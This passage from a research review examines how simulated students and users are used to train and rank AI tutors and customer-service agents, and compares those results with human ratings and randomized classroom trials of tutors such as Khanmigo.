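where the three rates are how often the simulated student switches to the correct answer after advice on the right misconception, advice on a different one, and the bare news that the answer is wrong. On arithmetic problems, a prompted Qwen model of the same size as StudentSim switched 94%, 93% and 92% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.01. StudentSimEval looks only at the first kind of advice, where 94% would count as excellent.

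StudentSim needs this control most in maths, where a model may be able to solve the problem again without using the advice. In chess, a small language model is unlikely to find the engine's best move by itself, so its improvement probably comes from what the tutor wrote.

Simulated students can be trained to react selectively. Do and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on synthetic replies in which the student corrects itself only when given the right advice, and its score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on Eedi's questions. But their ideal student is also an assumption. It never corrects itself just because it hears that an answer is wrong, while a real pupil who made a careless slip sometimes does. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need records of what real pupils did after being told they were wrong.

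### Training the chess tutor

The tutor is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that receives a picture of the board as well as text. It first learned by SFT to imitate written chess advice. Reinforcement learning then repeated these steps:

1. The tutor receives a position and the wrong move that a real player made in it.
2. It writes a piece of advice.
3. The simulated student, which does not change during training, reads the advice and chooses a new move.
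4. Stored evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish show how much better or worse the new move is than the old one.
5. GRPO compares four pieces of advice for the same position and makes the better ones more likely.

Stockfish measures positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The reward for the new move is

tanh(improvement / 500),

with the improvement capped at 1,500 centipawns in either direction. The tanh function flattens large values, so that a few decisive moves don't dominate training. An improvement of 100 centipawns earns 0.20, one of 500 earns 0.76 and one of 1,500 earns 0.995. An illegal move earns −1.

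Yang and colleagues compared three tutors. One had only SFT. The other two trained for 20 updates, one with GPT-5.4 as the student and the other with StudentSim. The StudentSim reward used the pooled model so that the tutor would learn to help players in general. The experiment therefore did not use the individual simulated students, which are the method's main novelty.

Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it. They made 74 annotations covering 30 positions, each rating all three tutors. A response counted as accurate if it contained no seriously misleading error. The players also rated the quality of the guidance and how well it suited a student who likes Socratic teaching.

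| Tutor | Accurate responses | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 56, 53 and 67 of the 74 annotations. The first two tutors differ by only three annotations, too few to show that training with GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate. StudentSim's lead is much larger, but three players annotated each of 16 positions. The annotations are therefore not independent, and the evidence is closer to 30 observations per tutor than to 74.

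The three strongest players, all rated 2000 or higher, saw an even bigger difference in accuracy. They accepted 28 of 30 responses from the StudentSim tutor, 21 from the tutor without reinforcement learning and 17 from the GPT-5.4 tutor. Their average ratings for the quality of the guidance differed less, at 3.17, 3.03 and 2.97.

### The two extra scorers

The StudentSim tutor did not differ from the GPT-5.4 tutor only in its simulated student. Its reward also had two added scorers that read the tutor's advice:

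reward = move quality × style factor × board factor.

The style factor is exp(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the advice is Socratic. The board factor is exp(−3e), where e combines the estimated probabilities of six errors in describing the board, such as naming the wrong square or a piece that isn't there. Both factors are at most 1.

Suppose, with invented values, that two pieces of advice are fully Socratic and both lead the student to a move 500 centipawns better. One describes the board fairly well (e = 0.1) and the other badly (e = 0.6). With StudentSim's reward, the first gets 0.76 × 0.74 ≈ 0.56 and the second 0.76 × 0.17 ≈ 0.13. With the GPT-5.4 reward, both get 0.76, so training doesn't favor the more accurate one.

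The players' accuracy rating measures much the same thing as the board factor, and their personalisation rating much the same as the style factor. The StudentSim tutor had its largest leads on these two ratings. On guidance quality, which had no dedicated scorer, it led the GPT-5.4 tutor by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain therefore cannot be credited to the simulated student alone, and the scorers could account for most of it.

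An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the effect, would help to separate these influences. The appendices contain several ablations for the simulated students but none for the tutor's reward. Yang and colleagues mention "reward-variant comparisons" when they list their computing costs, but give no results. A fuller test would train four tutors, two with each simulated student, using the scorers for one of each pair and omitting them for the other.

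Yang and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that the scorers depend on StudentSim too. Each scorer is a simple classifier that reads StudentSim's internal activations, which already encode the position and something about how players behave. GPT-5.4 is available only through an interface that hides its activations, so it can't support such a classifier. Access to activations is a practical advantage of a small open model, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. The board scorer was trained on labels from a rule-based chess program and GPT-5.4 itself, and the style scorer on labels from a classifier based on word frequencies. Yang and colleagues could have used these sources, or classifiers on any other open model, to score advice in the GPT-5.4 condition.

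Besides matching a student's taste, the style factor probably discourages the tutor from giving the answer away. StudentSim switches to the best move 99.6% of the time when the tutor explains the correction and 76.5% of the time when it asks questions. If success means an improvement of 500 centipawns and failure earns nothing, the average reward is 0.76 for explaining and 0.58 for asking questions. A reward based on move quality alone would therefore teach the tutor to give the answer away. The style factor for advice that is not Socratic at all is 0.14, which reduces the 0.76 to about 0.10. This works much like the leakage penalty in the maths environment of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues.

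The GPT-5.4 tutor had no such restraint, and GPT-5.4 gains even more from being told the correction. This may be why that tutor was rated lower for personalisation than the tutor without reinforcement learning.

As written, the formula also penalizes bad advice less if the advice misdescribes the board, because it multiplies the three parts. When the student's new move is worse than the old one, the move quality is negative, so a smaller factor brings the reward closer to zero. This may rarely matter, because the student starts from a mistake and usually improves on it.

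A more realistic simulated student also may not produce a better tutor. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman studied an older kind of dialogue system that learned its strategy from simulated users. When training data were sparse, a user that behaved randomly within certain limits worked as well as a more complex one, or better, because it exposed the system to more kinds of situations. A tutor trained against a chess student with similarly varied reactions would be a useful fourth condition and easy to add.

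### After the revised move

Each training episode ends when the student revises one move. The position is the same, the advice is still available, and the model playing the student has not changed. If one tutor names the best move and another explains the idea behind it, both get the same reward for move quality when the student plays that move, though only the explanation is likely to help in the player's next game.

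A test of transfer would give the student a new position that calls for the same idea, without the advice, much as Macina and colleagues do in maths. A test of retention would come days or weeks later, and a simulated student is of little use for this unless it forgets as people do. According to *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, current models reproduce learners' memory poorly.

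Yang and colleagues do not study learning and forgetting over many lessons or measure real students' progress, leaving both to later work. The public data would not be enough for either. Lichess records show whether a player repeats a kind of mistake months later, but not what advice the player received in between. Studies of real students rarely follow them for that long either. Adak and colleagues found only 10 studies that directly measured human learning, and only one of them tested transfer or delayed retention.

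## Whether simulations rank tutors as people do

Few studies measure what real students learn, so developers often choose between tutors by their results with simulated students. Simulated students don't have to resemble real ones in every way for this purpose, but their results have to rank the tutors in the same order as real students' results would. Turn-by-turn scores like those in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* measure only how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

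Suppose that real students solve 60% of test problems after lessons with tutor A, 50% with tutor B and 40% with tutor C. Two simulated students take the same lessons. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Replies that match a real student's | Tutor A | Tutor B | Tutor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | – | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Lifelike simulated student | 70% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Unlifelike simulated student | 30% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

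The lifelike simulated student writes like a real pupil but responds to the wrong aspects of a tutor's help, so the best tutor ranks last. Simulations with the unrealistic student rank the tutors correctly because better tutoring still helps it a little, even though it is far more able than a real pupil.

Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The unlifelike student scores 1. The lifelike student puts only B and C in the right order, so it scores (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

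The unlifelike student's results are still 35 to 45 points too high. This error doesn't affect a developer's choice between the three tutors, but it could badly mislead a school deciding whether tutor C is good enough to use.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Researchers met this problem long before language models could play students. Many of their simulated students came from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and it describes each skill with four probabilities:

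- P(L₀), that the student has mastered the skill before any practice
- P(T), that a student who hasn't mastered it does so at a given practice opportunity
- P(S), that a student who has mastered it slips and answers wrongly
- P(G), that a student who hasn't mastered it guesses correctly

Suppose that P(L₀) is 0.4, P(T) is 0.15, P(S) is 0.1 and P(G) is 0.2, and that the student answers the first problem correctly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the student had already mastered the skill is

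0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The student may also have learned something from the problem, so the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. After a wrong answer, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.22.

The same four numbers can be used to simulate a student. A program picks at random whether the student knows the skill, generates right and wrong answers accordingly, and gives the student a 15% chance of learning after each problem. Researchers can then try thousands of teaching policies and keep the one with the best simulated test scores. In this older work, the policies are mostly rules for choosing the next problem.

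However, which policy does best depends on the model's assumptions. In the standard version, students never forget, so a policy gains nothing by reviewing old skills after a week, although real pupils often need that review. Every problem on a skill is also assumed to teach equally well. A policy chosen for its results on such a model may have done well because of these assumptions, much as some of the language-model tutors did well because the student was overly cooperative.

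### Testing a policy on more than one student model

In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill describe how they fitted a student model to data from a fractions tutoring system and used it to derive an adaptive policy for choosing activities. Under that model, the adaptive policy taught much more than a baseline did, but there was no significant difference between the two with real pupils.

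Their remedy is a table of simulated results, with a column for each policy and a row for each student model. Researchers can use it to see whether a policy still wins under models it was not built on. For the fractions tutor, Bayesian knowledge tracing predicted a much smaller advantage for the adaptive policy, and a neural network predicted none. If the researchers had filled in the table before the experiment, they would have had reason to expect little advantage from the adaptive policy.

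The method is better at casting doubt on a tutoring policy than at confirming that it works. For example, if every student model in the table leaves out forgetting, a policy can rank first under all of them even though real pupils would forget most of what it taught.

*Where's the Reward?* (2019), by the same three researchers, reviewed experiments that compared policies from reinforcement learning with other ways of sequencing instruction for real learners. The learned policy did significantly better in over half of the studies. The approach worked best where theories from cognitive psychology constrained what the policy could do. A policy optimised on a student model can therefore help people, but the record is too mixed for a good simulated result to establish that it will. The true success rate may also be lower, since researchers are less likely to publish failures.

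Some recent work on language-model tutors follows the same principle. For example, the PEARL tutor by Chang and colleagues improved when tested with two older simulated students as well as its own. But all three results came from the same kind of automatic grading, so they could share its errors.

*Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (Meng and Lin, 2026) compares five tutors, whose ranking depended more on the judge than on the type of simulated student. The students were engaged, guessing their way through, stuck on one skill, off task, or a mixture of these. The tutors ranked in the same order with engaged and disengaged students, in both 10-turn and 20-turn conversations. When a second AI judge scored 200 of the transcripts, the correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.80. With five tutors and no ties, this means that two pairs of neighbouring tutors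 swapped places, and at least one swap involved first or last place.

The stable order is also less impressive because the students' behaviour hardly affected the scores, which changed by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the tutors cope with a bored student about as well as with a keen one, or the judge doesn't detect the difference. The judge did inflate scores slightly more when students were disengaged. Meng and Lin didn't have real students rank the tutors, so their result shows that the simulated rankings agree with one another, but not whether they match real students' rankings.

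### SimulatorArena

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated users with human ones. The researchers collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine language models, half about maths problems and half about writing a document. In the maths tutoring task, people chose a competition-style problem, worked on it with the tutor, submitted an answer and rated the tutor from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with the same models, while another copy of GPT-4o rated the conversations.

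They tried several ways of simulating the user. The simplest used a plain prompt, and a second had GPT-4o reason before writing each message. Further versions added a limit on message length, or a profile of the real user that covered writing style, interaction style (such as how often the user asks for clarification), knowledge, or all three.

The table shows some of the results for maths tutoring. The realism column gives the difference between a judge's accuracy at picking out the real user and the 50% expected by chance, so lower is more lifelike. The last three columns give Spearman correlations, which measure how closely human and simulated ratings rank items in the same order.

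| Simulated user | Words per message | Realism (points from 50%) | Single conversations | 27 groups | 9 tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 88 | 17.8 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| With reasoning | 90 | 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Interaction-style profile | 24 | 14.5 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing-style profile, length limit | 18 | 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Full profile, length limit | 19 | 13.6 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

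Each of the 27 groups contains one tutor's conversations at one level of difficulty. Dou and colleagues prefer this group-level measure because single conversations are noisy and there are only nine tutors. By this measure, profiles help considerably, and the interaction-style profile helps most.

But the last column comes closest to measuring whether simulations rank tutors correctly, and the profiles don't improve those results. The simulated user that reasoned but had no profile wrote almost six times as many words per message as real people, who averaged 15.5, yet it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of tutors correctly (a Kendall's tau of 0.89). The user with the interaction-style profile ordered 31 correctly. The difference of three pairs may well be chance, but it gives no reason to think a more lifelike user ranks tutors better. The most lifelike user in the table was also only average at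 matching people's ratings of the 27 groups.

The tutors in this experiment were fairly easy to rank because their average human ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. In the writing task, seven of the nine models had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and the correlation across models was no higher than 0.47 for any simulated user. How people ranked those seven probably depends on who happened to get which model, so a simulated user could hardly be expected to reproduce that order. But developers usually want to compare tutors that are about this close.

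Single conversations are hard to predict for a similar reason. In 34 cases, two people happened to work on the same problem with the same tutor. Their ratings differed by more than a point in 56% of these cases, and in 35% only one of them reached the right answer.

The judge accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. When GPT-4o rated the conversations with real people, its ratings correlated at 0.83 with the people's own across the 27 groups. Replacing the people with the best simulated user lowered the correlation only to 0.77. That seems encouraging, given that a simulated conversation costs $0.09 and one with a real person costs $5.33.

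But the profiles may make the agreement look better than it is. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation that the simulated user then had to recreate. If a person became curt because the tutor was confusing, the profile may describe a curt person, and the new conversation may go badly even if the tutor does better this time. Dou and colleagues avoided this when they later ranked 18 models by testing them all on the same set of profiles, but they had no human ranking of most of those models to check the result against.

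People's ratings also don't measure learning. In the tutoring data, Phi-3 medium got the second-lowest average rating, 5.67, yet its users reached the right answer 79% of the time, more often than users of any other model. Llama 3.1 70B was rated 8.18, and its users were right 64% of the time. The samples are small (33 and 50 conversations), and a right answer on a problem the tutor has just discussed is weak evidence of learning. Still, a simulation that perfectly reproduced people's ratings might rank the tutors wrongly for a school. To rank tutors by learning, researchers need to assign real students to them at random and test the students afterwards, as in *StudentBench* (2026).

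### Replacing simulated customers with people

Outside education, the closest comparisons of simulated users with real people involve AI agents for customer service. Two studies from 2026 use τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles bookings or orders for a simulated customer and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. GPT-5.2 was always the agent, and it succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, half of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of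 people's messages.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted τ-bench's shopping tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had completed them in five simulated runs, then chose three tasks at each of six levels from 0% to 100%. With American participants, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, close to the 50% average for the selected tasks in simulation, but the match was much worse at some levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

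Part of this mismatch may come from how the researchers selected the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that scored 0% would probably have scored higher in a second round of simulation too.

Replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of tasks, so two agents' scores are hardly comparable if they come from different simulated customers. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulated results were further from the results with the latter group. A ranking from one simulated customer might therefore hold for some users and not for others.

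In both studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither tests rankings directly. Simulated customers probably help some agents more than others, which could change the order, though raising every agent's score by 14 points would not. Suppose one agent asks good questions and succeeds with 65% of people, while another rarely asks but works well once it has the facts, and succeeds with 60%. A simulated customer who supplies everything in the first message might raise the first agent to 70% and the second to 78%.

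*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulation with a pilot of eight students. The simulation accurately predicted the students' experience of the system's chat mode, but it was too optimistic about tutor mode and too pessimistic about another aspect of the system.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. Tutoring researchers could do the same at a practical cost. They would also have to decide what to rank by, because people and programs can judge success differently. In the customer-service study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures.

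### Lifelike users and accurate rankings

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compare agent rankings based on simulated users with rankings based on real ones. They recreated 351 real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on projects such as apps, games and designs. Each of six simulated users then took the people's place with the same nine agents. A judge model labelled users' reactions to the work, and an agent's score rose when users accepted it and fell when they corrected or rejected it. The researchers also scored real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions with each agent.

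They also measured two kinds of realism: whether the simulated users as a group behave like real users, and whether each keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. All scores below run from 0 to 100. The ranking score also reflects how well the gaps between agents match those found with real users.

| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Realism as a group | Realism in each session |
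|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method (GPT-5 mini) | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ-bench's method (GPT-4.1) | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

SimulatorArena's method ranked the agents best, though its realism was only middling. It ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly (Kendall's tau of 0.67), while the more lifelike Sonnet 5 user ordered 26 correctly (0.44). Across the six simulated users, the ranking score has a rank correlation of about zero with group realism and about 0.5 with realism in each session, but six users are too few to establish either figure.

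The lead of four pairs could also be chance. *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates people using search engines, reports a tau of 0.66 for twelve systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.90. With only nine agents, the interval would normally be even wider. The "real" order of the agents also depends on the judge model's assessment of users' reactions, rather than on direct comparisons by people.

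One pair of conversations shows how a simulated user can fail to give the information needed to rank agents. The user wants a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivers two image files, while the other delivers only text that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user calls both results "perfect", so a judge that counts approvals gives the agents equal credit.

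Measures of realism can miss this kind of failure or even score it favourably. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately spoiled their simulated users in ten ways and tested whether the evaluation methods of four earlier studies detected the faults. None of the four detected when the simulated user favoured one agent and excused its mistakes, although this changed the agents' ranks. When the user approved broken work, all the measures from one earlier study scored the spoiled users higher than the originals almost every time. The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed the measures and the faults together.

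Realism does seem to help simulated users rank search systems accurately. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared several measures of realism with ranking accuracy. Simulated users that clicked as far down the results as real people do tended to rank systems more accurately. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.43, which would account for just under a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Realistic session lengths had no clear link to accuracy.

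The more important requirement was that simulated users could tell useful results from useless ones. Simulated users that considered only a result's position on the page ranked systems no better than chance in nearly all the datasets. *AutoSim* likewise attributes its accurate ranking to the model's judgements of relevance, and credits the simulated personality only with making the behaviour realistic.

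A simulated student should benefit more from good help than from poor help, by roughly the right amount. Do and colleagues' comparison of relevant and irrelevant advice tests this more directly than any comparison of wording. Many prompted students corrected themselves almost as often after irrelevant advice as after relevant advice, so they would rank tutors badly. The expert ratings in *StudentSim* show which of three chess tutors people preferred, but not whether a simulated player would have ranked them the same way.

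### Starting from a real lesson

TutorMoments, from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, reduces the simulated student's role. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues start with 462 transcripts of online lessons, mostly in maths, between human tutors and pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers read 122 of these and marked moments where the tutor made, or should have made, an important choice. At some of these moments the pupil needed support (scaffolding), and at others the pupil was ready for a greater challenge, such as explaining a correct answer.

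In one of the teachers' examples, a pupil starts a new problem and says they don't need help, but the tutor leads them through every step anyway. The teacher calls this over-scaffolding, because the pupil gets no chance to try and the tutor doesn't find out what the pupil understands. Tests that simply reward hints over answers could give this tutor a good score.

The test uses 260 moments of each kind. A language-model tutor reads the real lesson up to the chosen moment, then takes over and writes three turns. A simulated student replies after each of the first two. Claude Opus 4.8 then describes what the tutor did and decides whether it supported or challenged the student, and whether it over-scaffolded. A tutor succeeds if it makes the kind of move the teachers wanted without over-scaffolding.

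Zhang and colleagues ran each tutor with a plain prompt and with one that explains when to support and when to challenge. The table shows the percentage of moments each tutor handled successfully.

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Challenge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 | 85.8 | 20.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 83.1 | 8.5 | 79.2 |
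| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 | 71.2 | 8.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 89.6 | 22.3 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 | 88.5 | 15.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9 | 77.3 | 4.6 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1 | 73.8 | 2.3 | 40.4 |

The original human tutors scored 45.8% for support and 18.2% for challenge. The teachers had instructions to look for ineffective moments, so these scores don't come from a fair sample of the tutors' work.

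With a plain prompt, the language models mostly helped too much and hardly ever challenged the pupil. The detailed prompt improved every score, partly because it describes what the test rewards. It also changed the tutors' ranking. On challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fifth to second, and 5 of the 21 pairs of tutors changed places. A ranking of language models as tutors may therefore not hold for a company that writes its own prompt.

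A tutor can also score high without adapting to the pupil. If it offers support and asks for an explanation within the same three turns, it satisfies the test in both kinds of situation. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two situations. With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's scores rose sharply, but this difference barely changed.

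Starting from a real lesson makes tutors easier to compare, because they all face the same pupil at the same point, and most of what they know about the pupil comes from what the pupil really said and did. The score depends on the tutor's moves, so a simulated student who solves everything can't raise it directly. This matters because the simulated students in trial runs learned unnaturally well, even though they could read the rest of the original lesson. The researchers treat these students as placeholders.

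However, the test stops after five turns, and the main reason for simulating whole lessons is that a good move may help only later. The test can't show whether a challenge led to understanding or whether the tutor recovered from a bad hint. The starting point is also the result of another tutor's choices. If the tutor being tested had taught the whole lesson, it might have prevented the pupil's confusion or caused a different one, but the test doesn't measure this.

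The test uses teachers' opinions instead of results, and teachers don't always agree. When several of them commented on whether a moment called for support, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for challenge. The automatic scorer, which is also one of the competing tutors, adds its own errors. On lessons kept aside for testing, it found only 55% of the challenges that teachers had described, so tutors whose challenges are harder to spot may rank too low.

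Zhang and colleagues point out that the test ranks Opus above Sonnet and GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4 mini, as one would expect from the models' general ability. This is some evidence that the scores aren't just noise, but a more capable model isn't necessarily a better teacher. The researchers have not yet examined whether real students learn more from the tutors that score well.

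## Trials of AI tutors with real students

The simulated students described so far answer every message, never miss a lesson and have no other coursework. If there is a test, they take it as soon as the lesson ends, often with the tutor's explanations still in view. Real students can ignore a tutor that would have helped them, or do less of their other work because they have one. Randomized trials can detect such effects because assigning the tutor at random keeps the most motivated students from all ending up in one group.

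Most of the tutors in these trials are products that schools and universities already had or were considering, and none are the models that researchers trained in the environments above. The trials therefore test the assumptions behind the simulations rather than those models.

### A tutor that students can ignore

Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy, withholds answers and asks guiding questions, much as a tutor trained with a leakage penalty should. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

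The programme raised maths scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI found gains per hour of 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently, so the practice alone could explain the whole effect. Barshay (2026) concludes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor added nothing. This is slightly too strong, since no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and Oreopoulos and Low say they cannot rule out some contribution from the tutor.

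They are on firmer ground about how little pupils used the tutor. In the second year, they matched the messages of 563 pupils to records of their exercises. Nearly all the pupils (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. When pupils did write after a mistake, the median conversation had three pupil messages. Most of the messages required little thought:

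| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Something off task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers could show minimal effort, but Khanmigo asks short questions, and a cooperative pupil would answer them the same way. The simulated student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' maths environment is instructed to cooperate.

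A simulation with such a student can rank tutors wrongly even if it measures the effect of each conversation perfectly. Suppose one tutor raises a pupil's chance of solving the next problem by 30 percentage points, but pupils talk to it after only 17% of their mistakes (the rate in the trial; the other figures are hypothetical). Another raises the chance by 15 points, and pupils talk to it after half of their mistakes. The average gain per mistake is 5.1 points for the first tutor and 7.5 for the second. Because the simulated student always talks to the tutor, the simulation would show twice as large a gain for the first.

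Barshay reports that many pupils tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. If the refusals were why they stopped, a leakage penalty could make a tutor perform better in simulation but get used less in school. But the trial didn't include a version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so it cannot show that pupils would have used such a version more. The university assistant described below did give answers, and most students never opened it.

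In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor more visible by opening the chat window by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A later redesign makes Khanmigo step in automatically after a wrong answer, according to Barshay, but it came too late for the trial.

### Missed lessons and selective use

Simulated students also get every minute of teaching the experiment specifies. In Tennessee, the timetable allowed more than two hours of remedial maths a week, but pupils practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes. Schools cancelled or shortened sessions for reasons including tests, assemblies and staff absences. Attendance was 94% both with and without Khanmigo, but the sessions were compulsory, so the trial doesn't show whether a tedious tutor would drive pupils away from voluntary ones.

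Pupils may not use a tutor even when time is set aside for it. The SCALE Initiative's *Study* describes two randomized trials in which Stanford researchers followed about 350 elementary pupils who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. Among those assigned to work with it alone, just over 60% in one school district and 53% in the other ever logged on. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) adds that the pupils who logged on were more likely to be high performers already. The researchers don't know why the others never logged on. Some may have found the tutor dull, and some teachers may have given pupils something else to do.

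Comparing pupils who use a tutor a lot with those who don't is misleading because use is selective. This comparison is the main weakness of a more favourable study by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, described in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). A school district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle-school pupils access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor that can talk, type and draw on a shared whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

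The study did not assign pupils to these groups at random, so the heavier users may simply have been more motivated. Their teachers may also have differed, since some assigned Goblins to whole classes and others skipped it. Teachers were supposed to use it with struggling pupils, which could hide part of a real benefit if the comparison did not fully account for prior ability. The results could therefore overstate or understate the benefit. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial.

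The usage figures don't depend on that comparison. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, which is unusually high for educational software, though only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week or more. Liu suspects that pupils liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay suggests that having teachers choose the problems also helped. The environments described earlier have neither feature, since the student's only teacher there is the model in training.

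### An AI assistant in university courses

Liu's other study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect in the opposite direction. It was a randomized trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The assistant was a GPT-4o chatbot inside the university's online course system. It answered students' questions using passages it looked up in materials the instructor had selected.

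The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which would get the assistant. All students in a chosen instructor's sections could use it, but nobody had to. The other instructors taught as usual.

In the groups that contained sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. If grades follow a bell curve, that drop would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the online course system, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

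The abstract of a later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also gives the grade estimate for all courses. Grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, with P below 0.10. If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than one trial in ten, though researchers usually look for fewer than one in twenty. The comparison within the same course is fairer because the sections cover the same material, but it relies on fewer instructors.

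The number of instructors matters more than the number of students because the trial randomized instructors rather than students. Suppose average grades vary between instructors with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure), for example because some grade more strictly. With 15 instructors in each group, the gap between the groups' average grades would have a standard error of 0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.15. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 0.29 or more in either direction about one time in twenty. Comparing instructors of similar courses should reduce this variation, but it can't remove differences in how they teach and grade.

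### Can an unused tutor lower grades?

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues that many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. He praises the randomized design but points out that only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, and most other courses had almost none.

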